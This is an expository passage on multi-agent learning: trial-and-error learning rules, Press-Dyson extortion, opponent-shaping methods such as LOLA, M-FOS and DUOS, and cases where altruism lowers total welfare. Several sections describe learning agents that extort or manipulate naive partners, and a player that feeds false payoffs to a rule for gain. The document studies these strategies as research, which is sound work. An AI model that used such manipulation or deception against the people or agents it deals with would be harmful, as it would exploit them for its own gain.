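Over many rounds with the same agent, a partner can learn that the agent will keep conceding no matter what the partner does. This changes how much the concessions are worth to the pair.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, a player that switches from B to A against a partner that always plays B raises the total from 0.4 to 0.8 in every round. Now suppose the partner is a naive learner and the player always plays A. If the partner plays A with probability p, its expected payoff is 0.5p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.3p. This rises as p falls, so the partner drifts to B even if the pair began at (A,A). The total settles at 0.8 and can't return to the 1.0 of mutual cooperation while the player keeps choosing A.

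Conceding lowers the total only if a firmer player would have achieved a higher one. Suppose a firmer player would spend n rounds at (B,B) before its partner learned to cooperate, and the pair would then play (A,A). Over T rounds they would earn 0.4n + 1.0(T − n), compared with 0.8T under the concession. Firmness gives the higher total if T is more than 3n. If the partner needs 10 rounds to learn, conceding gives a higher total than firmness in games of fewer than 30 rounds and a lower total in longer ones.

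The partner might also never learn to cooperate, so in a very long game, staying firm gives a higher expected total than conceding only if the chance that the partner learns is above two thirds.

### A rule that leads learners to the highest total

Shah and Marden examine learners that follow a rule designed to maximise total welfare. Their motivating example is a wind farm, where each turbine slows the wind for those behind it and engineers lack an accurate model of the whole farm. The rule is completely uncoupled, meaning that each player uses only its own past actions and the payoffs it received. It doesn't know the payoff table or see what the others do or earn.

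The rule they test comes from a 2014 paper by Marden, Young and Pao. Each player has a baseline action, a baseline payoff and a mood, which is either content or discontent. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, ε is a small positive number, c is at least the number of players, and b is a number above 0 and at most 1. Each round works as follows:

1. A content player repeats its baseline action, except that with probability ε^c it tries another one. A discontent player picks an action at random.
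2. If a content player's action and payoff both match its baseline, nothing changes.
3. Otherwise, the player takes its latest action and payoff u as its new baseline. It becomes content with probability ε^(b(1−u)) and discontent if not.

High payoffs therefore satisfy a player more easily. With ε = 0.01 and b = 1, a player becomes content with a payoff of 0.8 about 40% of the time, with 0.5 in 10% of cases and with 0 in 1%. The pair settles only when both are content. The probability that both accept an outcome in the same round is

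ε^(b(1−u₁)) × ε^(b(1−u₂)) = ε^(b(2−W)),

which depends on the total W and not on how the players share it. It is 1% at (A,A), 0.4% at (A,B) and 0.06% at (B,B). Once content, the players rarely leave any outcome, because somebody has to experiment first. They spend most of their time where they settle most easily.

The rule also produces a kind of punishment that no player intends. At (A,B), player 1 gets nothing and is usually discontent. It then plays at random, which changes player 2's payoff and makes player 2 discontent as well.

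Marden, Young and Pao proved that as ε approaches zero, players who all follow the rule spend almost all their time at outcomes with the highest total payoff. The game has to be interdependent, meaning that any group smaller than the whole can change the payoff of at least one player outside it. According to *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (2025), variants that identify Nash equilibria add two more moods, hopeful and watchful.

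### One player that never changes its action

Now suppose player 1 always plays A, its own action in the best outcome, while player 2 follows the rule. Player 1 no longer has a mood, so its payoff no longer enters the calculation. With ε = 0.01 and b = 1, player 2 is about four times as likely to become content with the 0.8 it gets from B as with the 0.5 it gets from A, and the ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks. The pair settles at (A,B), with payoffs of 0 and 0.8. This outcome was unstable when player 1 also followed the rule, because player 1 became discontent with its payoff of 0.

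A player that picks its actions at random does slightly more harm. The other player's payoff keeps changing, so it stays discontent and plays at random too. All four outcomes then occur equally often, and the total payoff averages 0.75.

The loss can be much larger with three players. In another of Shah and Marden's examples, the three players' total payoff never exceeds 0.2 when player 3 plays A.

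| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 0, 0.1, 0 (total 0.1) | 0, 0.9, 0.1 (total 1.0) |
| Player 1 plays B | 0.1, 0, 0.1 (total 0.2) | 0.1, 0.1, 0 (total 0.2) |

If all three follow the rule, they settle at the total of 1.0. But if player 3 always plays B, player 1 gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B whatever player 2 does. Player 1 therefore learns to play B, and the total falls to 0.2. Player 1 gains 0.1 by switching to B, but player 2 loses 0.8. When player 3 follows the rule, player 2's discontent can unsettle player 3, whose changing actions then affect player 1. When player 3's action is fixed, player 2 can no longer influence player 1 in this way. Player 3 concedes nothing in this example, since 0.1 is the most it can get, but it acts as unconditionally as the player who always cooperates.

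### A player that is harder to satisfy

A learner that follows the rule can become the one that keeps conceding. Suppose player 2 uses b = 1/2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and player 1 uses b = 1, which makes player 1 less likely to accept any given payoff. Shah and Marden prove that the pair then settles where u₂ + 2u₁ is highest. This sum is 1.5 at (A,A) and 1.6 at (B,A), so player 1 defects and gets 0.8, while player 2 keeps cooperating and gets 0. With these payoffs, the same happens whenever player 1's weight is more than 5/3 times player 2's.

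If player 2 already uses b = 1, player 1 can't gain in this way, because b cannot exceed 1. Shah and Marden therefore construct a different rule for player 1. A content player using this rule never experiments, but it may become discontent even when nothing has changed, especially at low payoffs. With the functions they choose for this game and ε = 0.01, the player would become discontent in about one round out of three at a payoff of 0.5, but only about once in 840 rounds at 0.8. It therefore keeps disrupting mutual cooperation, but rarely disrupts play once player 2 cooperates and gets nothing in return.

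As ε approaches zero, play against followers of the original rule always settles at an outcome that gives this player its highest possible payoff. The player has to know that payoff and the smallest gap between its payoffs to choose suitable functions.

### Why a better rule would not solve this

Shah and Marden also prove that other rules share these weaknesses. Their first proof shows that no completely uncoupled rule can find the highest total in every interdependent game when one player's action is fixed, even if that action belongs to the best outcome.

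In the three-player game with player 3 fixed at B, a robust rule has to lead player 1 to A, because the total of 1.0 can be reached only if player 1 plays A. If one payoff changes, so that player 2 gets 0 instead of 0.9 when player 1 plays A and player 2 plays B, the highest total becomes 0.2. With player 3 still at B, that total can be reached only if player 1 plays B. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, 0 from A and 0.1 from B. A rule that uses only these payoffs behaves the same way in both games, so it fails in at least one.

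The second proof concerns profitable deviation. Suppose a completely uncoupled rule leads to the highest total payoff in every interdependent game when everyone follows it. Player 1 can run the same rule on false payoffs.

| Outcome | Player 1's true payoff | Payoff fed to the rule | Player 2's payoff | Sum the rule maximises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| (A,B) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
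| (B,A) | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| (B,B) | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.21 |

Play unfolds as it would in a game with the false payoffs, so the rule must lead to (B,A), which has the highest total in that game. Player 1's true payoff there is 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it had followed the rule honestly. Any rule of this kind that finds the best total for honest players also lets a player gain by lying about its payoffs.

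Both proofs require a rule that works in every interdependent game, which is a strong demand. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that knows the payoff table can work out its partner's move from its own payoff, since A yields 0.5 if the partner cooperated and 0 if it didn't. It could then stop cooperating with a defector, as grim trigger does. The theorems also describe only long-run play and assume that the other players never abandon their rule. Shah and Marden suggest that communication or coordination may offer a way around these results.

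### Extortion

A player can exploit a learner even with a simple fixed strategy. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a fixed relation between the two long-run payoffs, whatever the other does. An extortion strategy enforces

u₁ − P = χ(u₂ − P),

where P is the payoff from mutual defection and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. Whenever the partner gains one unit over mutual defection, the extortioner gains χ. At χ = 1 the two payoffs are equal, and one strategy that achieves this is tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move.

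A player can enforce such a relation by remembering only the previous round. With the payoffs used here and χ = 3, one extortion strategy cooperates with probability 0.7 after mutual cooperation and with probability 0.6 after a round in which it defected and its partner cooperated. It always defects after the partner defects. A partner that always defects gets 0.2. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates two thirds of the time, and the payoffs are 0.6 for the extortioner and 0.33 for the partner. The partner can't get more than 0.33, so its best response is to always cooperate.

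The total is then 0.93, far above the 0.4 of mutual defection and only slightly below 1.0. Even with an extremely high χ, it would stay above 0.88 as long as the partner kept cooperating. Extortion lowers the total much more when the partner refuses to cooperate. Two such extortioners end up at (B,B), because 0.2 each is the only pair of payoffs that satisfies both demands. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that such strategies are unstable in an evolving population.

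Against an extortioner that never changes its strategy, a partner that refuses to cooperate lowers its own payoff by 0.13 per round and the total by 0.53. Press and Dyson point out that a partner that can reason about its opponent's thinking may do better. The game then resembles an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and both get nothing if the other rejects it. *Outlearning extortioners* likewise argues that unbending strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

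Suppose that n rounds of refusal would persuade the extortioner to cooperate fairly. Refusing raises the partner's payoff if the game lasts more than 1.8n rounds. It raises the total payoff only if the game lasts more than 9n rounds, because each round of refusal greatly reduces the total and fair cooperation adds just 0.07 per round. Between 1.8n and 9n rounds, giving in is worse for the partner but better for the total.

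People often give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes experiments that paired people with computer players. If the game was long enough and people knew they were playing against a computer, the extortion strategy earned more than a generous one. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. A plausible reason is that people see little point in punishing a program they don't expect to change.

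### Steering a naive learner

An agent can also learn to extort. LOLA, the shaping method that looks one step ahead at its partner's learning, first appeared in Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. If x and y are numbers that describe the two players' strategies, player 1 changes x by

δ × [∂u₁/∂x + η × (∂u₁/∂y) × (∂²u₂/∂x∂y)],

where δ is its own step size and η is the step size it expects of its partner. A naive learner would use only the first term in the brackets, the slope of its own payoff. The second term multiplies the value to player 1 of a change in y by the effect of x on the direction in which the partner learns. When a strategy consists of several numbers, vectors and matrices of slopes take the place of the single ones.

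If x is simply the probability of playing A, the second term further discourages cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, ∂²u₂/∂x∂y is −0.1, because the partner gains more by defecting the more often player 1 cooperates. Shaping can encourage cooperation only if player 1's strategy responds to what the partner does.

Suppose instead that player 1 plays A with probability z after its partner plays A, and never after B. If the partner plays A with probability y, the long-run payoffs are

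u₁ = 0.2 + 0.6y − 0.2zy − 0.1zy²,

u₂ = 0.2 − 0.2y + 0.6zy − 0.1zy².

When z and y are both 0.5, the naive term for z is −0.125 and the shaping term is 0.225η. A naive learner would therefore reciprocate less and less, while a LOLA learner with η above about 0.56 would reciprocate more. Once z is above 0.5, the partner's payoff rises with y up to y = 1, so a naive partner learns to cooperate fully.

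But once the partner always cooperates, player 1 gets 0.8 − 0.3z, so it does best by lowering z to just above 0.5. The payoffs are then about 0.65 for player 1 and 0.25 for its partner. Player 1 is now extorting its partner through the same responsiveness that taught the partner to cooperate.

LOLA doesn't plan that far ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M-FOS, which has a longer horizon and needs no model of how the partner learns. M-FOS treats the partner's whole learning process as a larger game in which each move is a complete episode of the original one. After every episode, the partner updates its strategy using its own learning rule. A neural network then takes both players' latest strategies as input and outputs the next strategy for the shaper, the agent using M-FOS. The network learns by trial and error to maximise the shaper's total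 payoff over 100 episodes.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also give their language-model shaper a long horizon by updating it only after it has observed several of its partner's updates.

Levi and colleagues' method, SaSa, uses random sampling instead of slopes. At each step, the agent considers 20 random changes to its own strategy. For each one, it draws 20 random changes to its partner's strategy and assumes the partner would choose the one best for the partner. The agent then moves a tenth of the way towards the changed strategy that would give it the highest payoff.

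### What the shaper gains and the pair loses

The experiments with these methods use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets −3 and the other gets 0. The table shows average payoffs per round. The SaSa result comes from Levi and colleagues, and the other results come from Lu and colleagues.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent | Total |
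|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.98 | −1.98 | −3.96 |
| LOLA and a naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 | −2.82 |
| SaSa and a naive learner | −0.73 | −1.98 | −2.71 |
| M-FOS and a naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 | −2.65 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 | −2.82 |
| Two LOLA learners | −1.09 | −1.09 | −2.18 |
| Two M-FOS agents | −1.01 | −1.01 | −2.02 |

SaSa's result is an average over 100 trials after 5,000 learning steps. Compared with mutual cooperation, the shaper gains 0.27 and the naive learner loses 0.98, so the total falls by 0.71. Compared with two naive learners, the total rises by 1.25, all of which goes to the shaper. Whether SaSa lowers the total therefore depends on whether the pair could otherwise have reached mutual cooperation.

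M-FOS leaves its partner, a naive learner, with less than the −2 that the partner could guarantee itself by always defecting. It first plays tit-for-tat until the learner becomes cooperative. It then alternates between extortion and outright defection, exploiting how gradually the learner corrects its strategy. Against a partner that always found an almost perfect reply, M-FOS settled on a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion and earned −0.71.

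In the three pairings of a shaper with a naive learner, the naive learner's payoff falls from −1.52 to −2.14 while the total rises. The differences in the total are small and the step sizes vary, so the order of the totals may mean little. Still, a stronger shaper evidently does not have to lower the total. It can get more cooperation from its partner while cooperating less in return.

Shaping methods commonly learn to extort naive learners. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), all the shaping methods tested arrived at extortion-like strategies. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) also found extortion, but with different timing from Press and Dyson's strategies, which maximise the payoff once the partner has finished learning. A shaper that counts its payoff over the whole learning process has a reason to reward cooperation while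 the partner is still learning.

Lee and colleagues used DUOS, their learned shaper, to test how much the timing matters. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3. DUOS averaged 3.96 and its opponent, a naive learner, averaged 0.90. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 93% of rounds and DUOS in 16%. When the researchers replayed the games with DUOS using its final strategy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in 14% of rounds. The naive learner's one-sided cooperation therefore resulted from how DUOS had behaved earlier, and an evaluator who looked only at the final strategies would miss this cause.

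### When both agents shape each other

Shaping can also lead agents to reciprocate where naive learners do not. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents 50 times, with strategies that depended on the previous round. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 each, while two LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat in 81% of cases. Each LOLA learner acts only in its own interest, but it responds to its partner's attempts to shape it.

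The researchers also used the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. An agent therefore adds 1 to the total by taking a coin of its own colour and subtracts 1 by taking one of the other colour. Two naive learners picked up coins indiscriminately, for an average total of zero. Two LOLA learners chose their own colour about 80% of the time, which adds an average of 0.6 per coin. When they had to infer each other's strategies from behaviour, this fell to about 60%, or 0.2 per coin.

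Foerster and colleagues tested a version of LOLA that expected its partner to use LOLA, and it gained nothing. It earned −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA learner, which earned −1.14, while two ordinary LOLA learners earned −1.04 each. But M-FOS, which looks further ahead, exploited LOLA, as the table shows, and lowered the total by 0.64 compared with two LOLA learners. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS by two methods and reported the better result for each pairing. The version that exploited LOLA was trained with a genetic algorithm. The version trained by reinforcement learning earned −1.03 against LOLA, which earned −1.02, so the two almost reached mutual cooperation.

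How well an agent does with other learning agents depends heavily on its training partners. M-FOS reached −1.01 with other M-FOS agents after a training schedule that began with naive learners and gradually replaced them with other shapers. In Lee and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, M-FOS and SHAPER, which had trained only with naive learners, scored 1.42 and 1.35 against each other, less than half the payoff from mutual cooperation. DUOS, which trained partly with copies of itself, scored 2.93 per copy in self-play.

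Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, traced how extortion can turn into cooperation. They used sequence models, neural networks that can adapt to a partner during a game by using the record of earlier rounds. Each game lasted 100 rounds. The researchers proceeded in three steps:

1. They trained an agent against many fixed strategies chosen at random. It learned to identify its partner's strategy within a game and to give the best response.
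2. They stopped this agent's training and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They let two extortioners train against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within games and then through further training.

Weis and colleagues' extortioners could still adapt, so each had something to gain by rewarding the other's cooperation. Two of Press and Dyson's extortioners get stuck at mutual defection instead, because neither can change.

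The researchers then showed that agents could reach cooperation without these separate stages if they played half their games with other learners and half with random fixed strategies. When the agents trained only with other learners, they ended in mutual defection. The same happened when the researchers told the agents at the start of each game whom they were facing. Agents that didn't have to work out their partner's strategy had less reason to adapt during the game, and without that adaptation their partners couldn't shape them.

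## When partly altruistic agents reach worse equilibria

Most of the learners described so far pursued only their own reward. A designer can instead make an agent give some weight to total welfare. Such an agent makes some concessions without any threat or reward from its partner, and these concessions often raise total welfare. But altruism also changes which outcomes are equilibria, and altruistic agents sometimes settle in an equilibrium with lower total welfare than selfish agents would have reached.

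### Giving weight to the total

In the altruistic version of a game, player i chooses its strategy to maximise

(1 − α)u_i + αW.

The altruism weight α runs from 0, for a selfish player, to 1, for a player that cares only about the total. The expression equals u_i + α(W − u_i), where W − u_i is the other players' total payoff, so a player with α = 0.5 values a unit of someone else's payoff half as much as a unit of its own. Welfare is still the sum of the original payoffs, without the altruistic part.

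An altruistic player makes a concession if α times the others' gain exceeds its own loss. Since α is at most 1, the others must gain more than the player loses, so the concession raises total welfare as long as nobody else changes strategy. Altruism can therefore lower total welfare only if the others react to the concession or the players settle in a different equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, altruism raises total welfare. Cooperating with a defector lowers a player's payoff by 0.2 and raises its partner's by 0.6, so a player is willing to do it once α is above 1/3. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the player's payoff by 0.3 and raises the partner's by 0.5, so α must be above 0.6. As α rises, the players go from mutual defection (a total payoff of 0.4) to an equilibrium in which one of them cooperates (0.8), and then to mutual cooperation (1.0).

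Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, study the smallest weight at which an outcome with the highest total welfare becomes an equilibrium. In this game, that weight is 0.6. They show that such an outcome remains an equilibrium at every higher weight. In some games, including a version of the tragedy of the commons, no weight below 1 is enough.

At α = 1, every player wants the highest total, so the outcome that achieves it is always an equilibrium. But perfect altruists can still get stuck at a lower total if two of them would have to change strategies at the same time to raise it.

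### Altruists who won't study

In *When altruism lowers total welfare*, Corts shows that players who care about others, but less than about themselves, can end up with lower total welfare than selfish players. This can happen even without the coordination problem that, as noted earlier, altruism can create.

An exam graded on a curve illustrates the coordination problem. Two students each decide whether to study. Studying teaches them something, but a student who studies alone lowers the other's grade. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

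| | Student 2 studies | Student 2 doesn't study |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 studies | 5, 5 (total 10) | 5, 1 (total 6) |
| Student 1 doesn't study | 1, 5 (total 6) | 4, 4 (total 8) |

A selfish student gets 5 from studying whatever the other does, and 1 or 4 from not studying. So both study, and the total is 10, the highest in the table.

Now suppose the students are altruistic and neither is studying. A student who starts to study gains 1 and costs the other 3. If α is above 1/3, the student prefers not to, so a second equilibrium appears with a total of 8. Both would be better off if they both studied, but neither wants to lower the other's grade. They may still reach the better equilibrium, which exists at every α, but selfish students were certain to reach it.

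### One equilibrium, and a lower total

Corts's other claim is more surprising, because it doesn't depend on the players picking the wrong equilibrium. Suppose player 1 owns a machine and can keep it or lend it to player 2. Player 2 can work carefully or in a hurry. Hurrying damages a borrowed machine, and if player 1 keeps the machine, it spoils a job the two have in common. These illustrative payoffs produce the effect:

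| | Player 2 works carefully | Player 2 hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps the machine | 10, 4 (total 14) | 4, 0 (total 4) |
| Player 1 lends the machine | 9, 8 (total 17) | 1, 12 (total 13) |

If both players are selfish, player 1 keeps the machine, player 2 works carefully, and the total is 14. Lending the machine to a careful partner would lower player 1's payoff by 1 and raise player 2's by 4, so player 1 prefers to lend when α is above 1/4. With these payoffs, the threshold is the same if player 2 hurries.

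Player 2 then decides how to treat the machine. Hurrying gives player 2 a gain of 4 and player 1 a loss of 8, so player 2 hurries unless α is above 1/2.

| Altruism weight of both players | Only equilibrium | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Keep, work carefully | 14 |
| Between 1/4 and 1/2 | Lend, hurry | 13 |
| Above 1/2 | Lend, work carefully | 17 |

In the middle range of altruism, player 1 cares enough to lend the machine, but player 2 doesn't care enough to be careful with it. The direct effect of lending is +3, and the effect of player 2's reaction is −4. Player 1's payoff falls from 10 to 1, yet player 1 still wouldn't take the machine back, because player 2 would lose 12. A small increase in altruism from zero can therefore make the outcome worse, although a larger increase on both sides solves the problem.

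### Worst cases across whole classes of games

A designer who doesn't know exactly which game the agents will play can use the price of anarchy to get a guarantee that covers many games. When players have costs instead of payoffs, the price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A price of anarchy of 2 means that no equilibrium costs more than twice the optimum.

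Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, worked out how this ratio changes with altruism in several classes of games. In a linear congestion game, players choose sets of resources, such as the roads along a route, and the cost of using each resource rises linearly with the number of users. If all players have the same weight α, the worst ratio across all such games is exactly

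(5 + 4α)/(2 + α).

This is 2.5 for selfish players and 3 for players who care only about the total.

One of their examples reaches this bound with three players, and at α = 1 it can be read as a small road network. Each driver can take a short route of one main road and one side street, or a long route of two main roads and one side street. Each driver's delay on a side street equals the number of drivers on it, and the delay on a main road is twice the number of drivers on that road.

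| Choices | Each driver's cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| All take their short routes | 3 | 9 |
| All take their long routes | 9 | 27 |
| One switches from long to short | 8 for the driver who switches, 9 and 10 for the others | 27 |

When all three drivers take their short routes, no two of them share a road. When all three take their long routes, every main road carries two drivers. If one driver switches from the long route to the short one, that driver saves 1 but adds 1 to the others' combined cost, so the total cost stays at 27. A perfect altruist therefore has no reason to switch, and all three can remain on their long routes at three times the lowest possible total.

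A selfish driver would switch to the short route to lower their cost by 1. The short route has a lower cost for a selfish driver whatever the others do, so three selfish drivers always reach the total of 9. The selfish bound of 2.5 comes from a version of the network in which main roads cost no more per user than side streets.

The proof of the general bound starts from what it means to be in equilibrium. Let s be an equilibrium and s* the outcome with the lowest total cost. Write C_i for player i's own cost, C₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and (s*_i, s₋ᵢ) for the outcome in which only player i has switched to its part of s*. The proof then takes three steps:

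1. Player i doesn't want to make this switch, so C_i(s) is at most C_i(s*_i, s₋ᵢ) + α[C₋ᵢ(s*_i, s₋ᵢ) − C₋ᵢ(s)].
2. Adding these inequalities for all players gives the total cost C(s) on the left. In a linear congestion game, the right-hand side is never more than λC(s*) + μC(s), with λ = (5 + 4α)/3 and μ = (1 − α)/3.
3. Solving for C(s) shows that it is at most λ/(1 − μ) times C(s*), which is the bound above.

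The term in square brackets is the harm that the switch would do to others. A selfish player ignores this harm, but an altruist won't switch if it is large enough, so more outcomes can be equilibria. The same argument shows that the bound holds for agents that are still learning, even if they never reach an equilibrium, as long as each one's average cost, including the altruistic part, ends up no higher than its best fixed strategy would have given it.

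### Where the bound rises, stays or falls

Altruism can do much more damage in cost-sharing games, where each facility has a fixed price that its users split evenly. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the work, proves that the worst ratio for n players with the same altruism level α is n/(1 − α), which grows without limit as α approaches 1.

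Suppose two players with α = 0.5 share a facility that costs 4, although another would serve them both for 1. They pay 2 each. A player who moves alone to the cheaper facility saves 1 but makes the other pay 2 more. With α = 0.5, these effects cancel, so neither player has a reason to move, and the pair pays four times as much as necessary. A selfish player would have moved. At α = 1, neither would move alone even if the expensive facility cost 1,000, because the group would then have to pay for both.

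In a valid utility game, players choose resources that produce a common value with diminishing returns, and each player receives at least what it adds to that value. Companies choosing where to open facilities are one example. The best possible total is at most twice the total in any equilibrium, and this bound is the same at every level of altruism.

Altruism improves the bound in symmetric singleton congestion games, where every player picks one resource from the same list, like jobs choosing a machine. With linear costs, the worst ratio is 4/(3 + α), which falls from 4/3 for selfish players to 1 for perfect altruists. This applies only if players don't randomise. Suppose m players each pick one of m identical machines at random, and each player's cost equals the number of players on their machine. The expected total cost is 2m − 1, compared with m if each player had their own machine.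 This is an equilibrium at any α, because altruists also have no reason to prefer one machine over another. The ratio is close to 2 when m is large.

A higher worst case doesn't mean that altruists usually do worse, because the bounds describe only the least favourable equilibrium of the least favourable game in each class, not how often players reach it. In the road network, perfect altruists get stuck only if all three are on their long routes. Once one of them tries the short route, each of the others can lower the total by following, and the group reaches the best outcome. A learner that explores a little would probably find it quickly. The expensive shared facility is harder to leave, since at α = 1 a player that moves alone raises the total.

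The best equilibrium improves with altruism. Chen and colleagues show that in linear congestion games, its total cost is at most 2/(1 + α) times the optimum, a bound that falls from 2 to 1 as the level of altruism, α, rises from 0 to 1. Altruism therefore widens the range of possible results in these games. They knew of no systematic study of whether real systems end up nearer the best or the worst equilibrium.

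### Altruists among selfish players

So far, all players have had the same altruism weight. A designer who controls only some of the agents will face a mix of altruists and selfish players. In *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) ask when adding altruists lowers the average payoff in a very large population.

Each member cooperates or defects and gets the average payoff from meeting everyone else. Let R be the payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, S from cooperating with a defector and T from defecting against a cooperator. If a share u of the population cooperates, the average payoff is

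W(u) = (R + P − S − T)u² + (S + T − 2P)u + P.

Selfish members choose the action that gives them more. One member can't noticeably affect the average, so altruists choose the action that would raise W if slightly more people took it.

If R + P is less than S + T, the graph of W is concave, like a hill. Altruists then move the population toward higher welfare, and Hill and colleagues prove that altruists can't lower welfare compared with a wholly selfish population. The Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section is an example, since 0.5 + 0.2 is less than 0 + 0.8. Altruists can lower welfare only if the graph is convex, like a valley, and there are enough of them.

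Hill and colleagues' example has R = 21, S = 1, T = 22 and P = 20, which gives W(u) = 18u² − 17u + 20. The average payoff is 20 if everyone defects and 21 if everyone cooperates, but it falls to about 16 when 47% cooperate. It falls because a lone cooperator loses 19 while the defector they meet gains only 2.

Selfish members always defect, so the result depends on what the altruists do. If fewer than 47% of the population are altruists, they defect too, because cooperating would lower the average. With more of them, there are several equilibria. They may all defect, for an average of 20. They may split so that exactly 47% of the population cooperates, which is the bottom of the valley and the 20% loss that Hill and colleagues report. Or they may all cooperate, with these results:

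| Share of altruists, all cooperating | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16.0 |
| 60% | 16.3 |
| 80% | 17.9 |
| 94.4% | 20.0 |
| 100% | 21.0 |

The split that gives the lowest average welfare would probably not last among learners. If slightly more altruists cooperate, further cooperation raises the average, which gives the remaining altruists a reason to join in. Cooperation by all the altruists is more stable, but it still lowers welfare unless they make up more than 94.4% of the population. At 60%, each altruist gets 13 and each selfish member gets 21.2. Each altruist sees that a little more cooperation would raise the average and a little less would lower it. But the selfish members won't cooperate, so the population can't reach the higher welfare of full cooperation. Returning to the average of 20 that it had without cooperation would require the altruists to stop together.

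### Weaker threats

Altruism can also undermine an agreement that selfish players would keep. The threat to withdraw cooperation deters betrayal only if the players would carry it out and it would hurt the betrayer. Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruists may be very reluctant to punish a betrayal, which makes their agreements hard to enforce.

Suppose two siblings can help each other once a month. A big favour lowers the giver's payoff by 10 and raises the receiver's by 20. A small favour lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 8. If both do big favours every month, each gains 10 a month, for a total of 20.

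If the siblings are selfish, neither would do any favours without an agreement. Suppose they agree to do big favours, and the agreement ends for good if either breaks it (grim trigger). A sibling who breaks it gets 20 once and nothing afterwards, while one who keeps it gets 10 each round. With discount factor γ, keeping it is at least as good if 10/(1 − γ) ≥ 20, or γ ≥ 0.5.

Now let α be 0.2. A small favour gives the other sibling 8, which the giver values at 1.6. The giver loses only 1, so small favours continue even after the agreement ends. A big favour is still not worthwhile without an agreement, because the giver values the other's 20 at 4 and loses 10. The values below include the weight each sibling gives to the other's payoff.

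| Situation | Selfish siblings | Siblings with α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both do big favours | 10 | 12 |
| One breaks the agreement, that month | 20 | 18.6 |
| Every month after the agreement ends | 0 | 8.4 |
| Patience needed to keep the agreement | γ ≥ 0.5 | γ ≥ 0.65 |

The altruistic siblings gain less from breaking the agreement, 6.6 instead of 10. But the punishment for breaking it is also much milder, because the other sibling will go on doing small favours. At γ = 0.6, selfish siblings can maintain a total of 20 a month, while the altruistic ones fall back to small favours and a total of 14.

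Their altruism helps if no agreement is possible, since selfish siblings would then do nothing for each other. Above α = 0.4, altruistic siblings also need less patience than selfish ones to keep an agreement, and above 0.75 they do big favours without one. At lower weights, a threat harsher than a return to small favours might save the agreement, but the siblings would have to be willing to carry it out.

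Povey (2010), in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, names three effects of altruism, of which only the first favours cooperation. Altruists have less desire to harm others (the temptation effect), they are less willing to punish (the willingness effect), and some punishments hurt them less (the severity effect). For instance, a fine that the authorities redistribute is less painful for someone who is glad that others receive the money.

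Bernheim and Stark also point out that others can exploit an altruist, and that the altruist may take undesirable steps in advance to discourage this. A parent who knows that a child will overspend and then ask for help might lock away the family's savings so that nobody can use them. Both may end up worse off than if the parent had been able to refuse.

### Learners in Stag Hunts

In another class of games, altruism reliably makes the better equilibrium easier to reach. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) study Stag Hunts in which hunting alone is risky. In their basic version, each player gets 2 if both hunt the stag. A player who gathers food always gets 1, and one who hunts alone loses g.

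The game is in equilibrium if both players hunt, for a total payoff of 4, or if both gather, for a total of 2. Which equilibrium a pair of learners reaches depends on how likely each thinks the other is to hunt. If g = 2, a selfish player prefers to hunt only if it thinks the other will hunt with a probability above 75%. If both players start with lower estimates, each sees the other gathering and becomes even less inclined to hunt.

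Let a be the payoff when both choose the risky action A and d the payoff when both choose the other action, B. If the choices differ, the player who chose A gets c and the one who chose B gets b. In terms of the altruism weight used here, a player prefers A if it expects A from its partner with a probability above

p* = [(d − c) + α(d − b)] / [(1 + α)(a + d − b − c)].

In the Stag Hunt with g = 2, p* falls from 75% at α = 0 to 37.5% at α = 1. An altruist needs less confidence in its partner, so the pair reaches the better equilibrium from more starting points.

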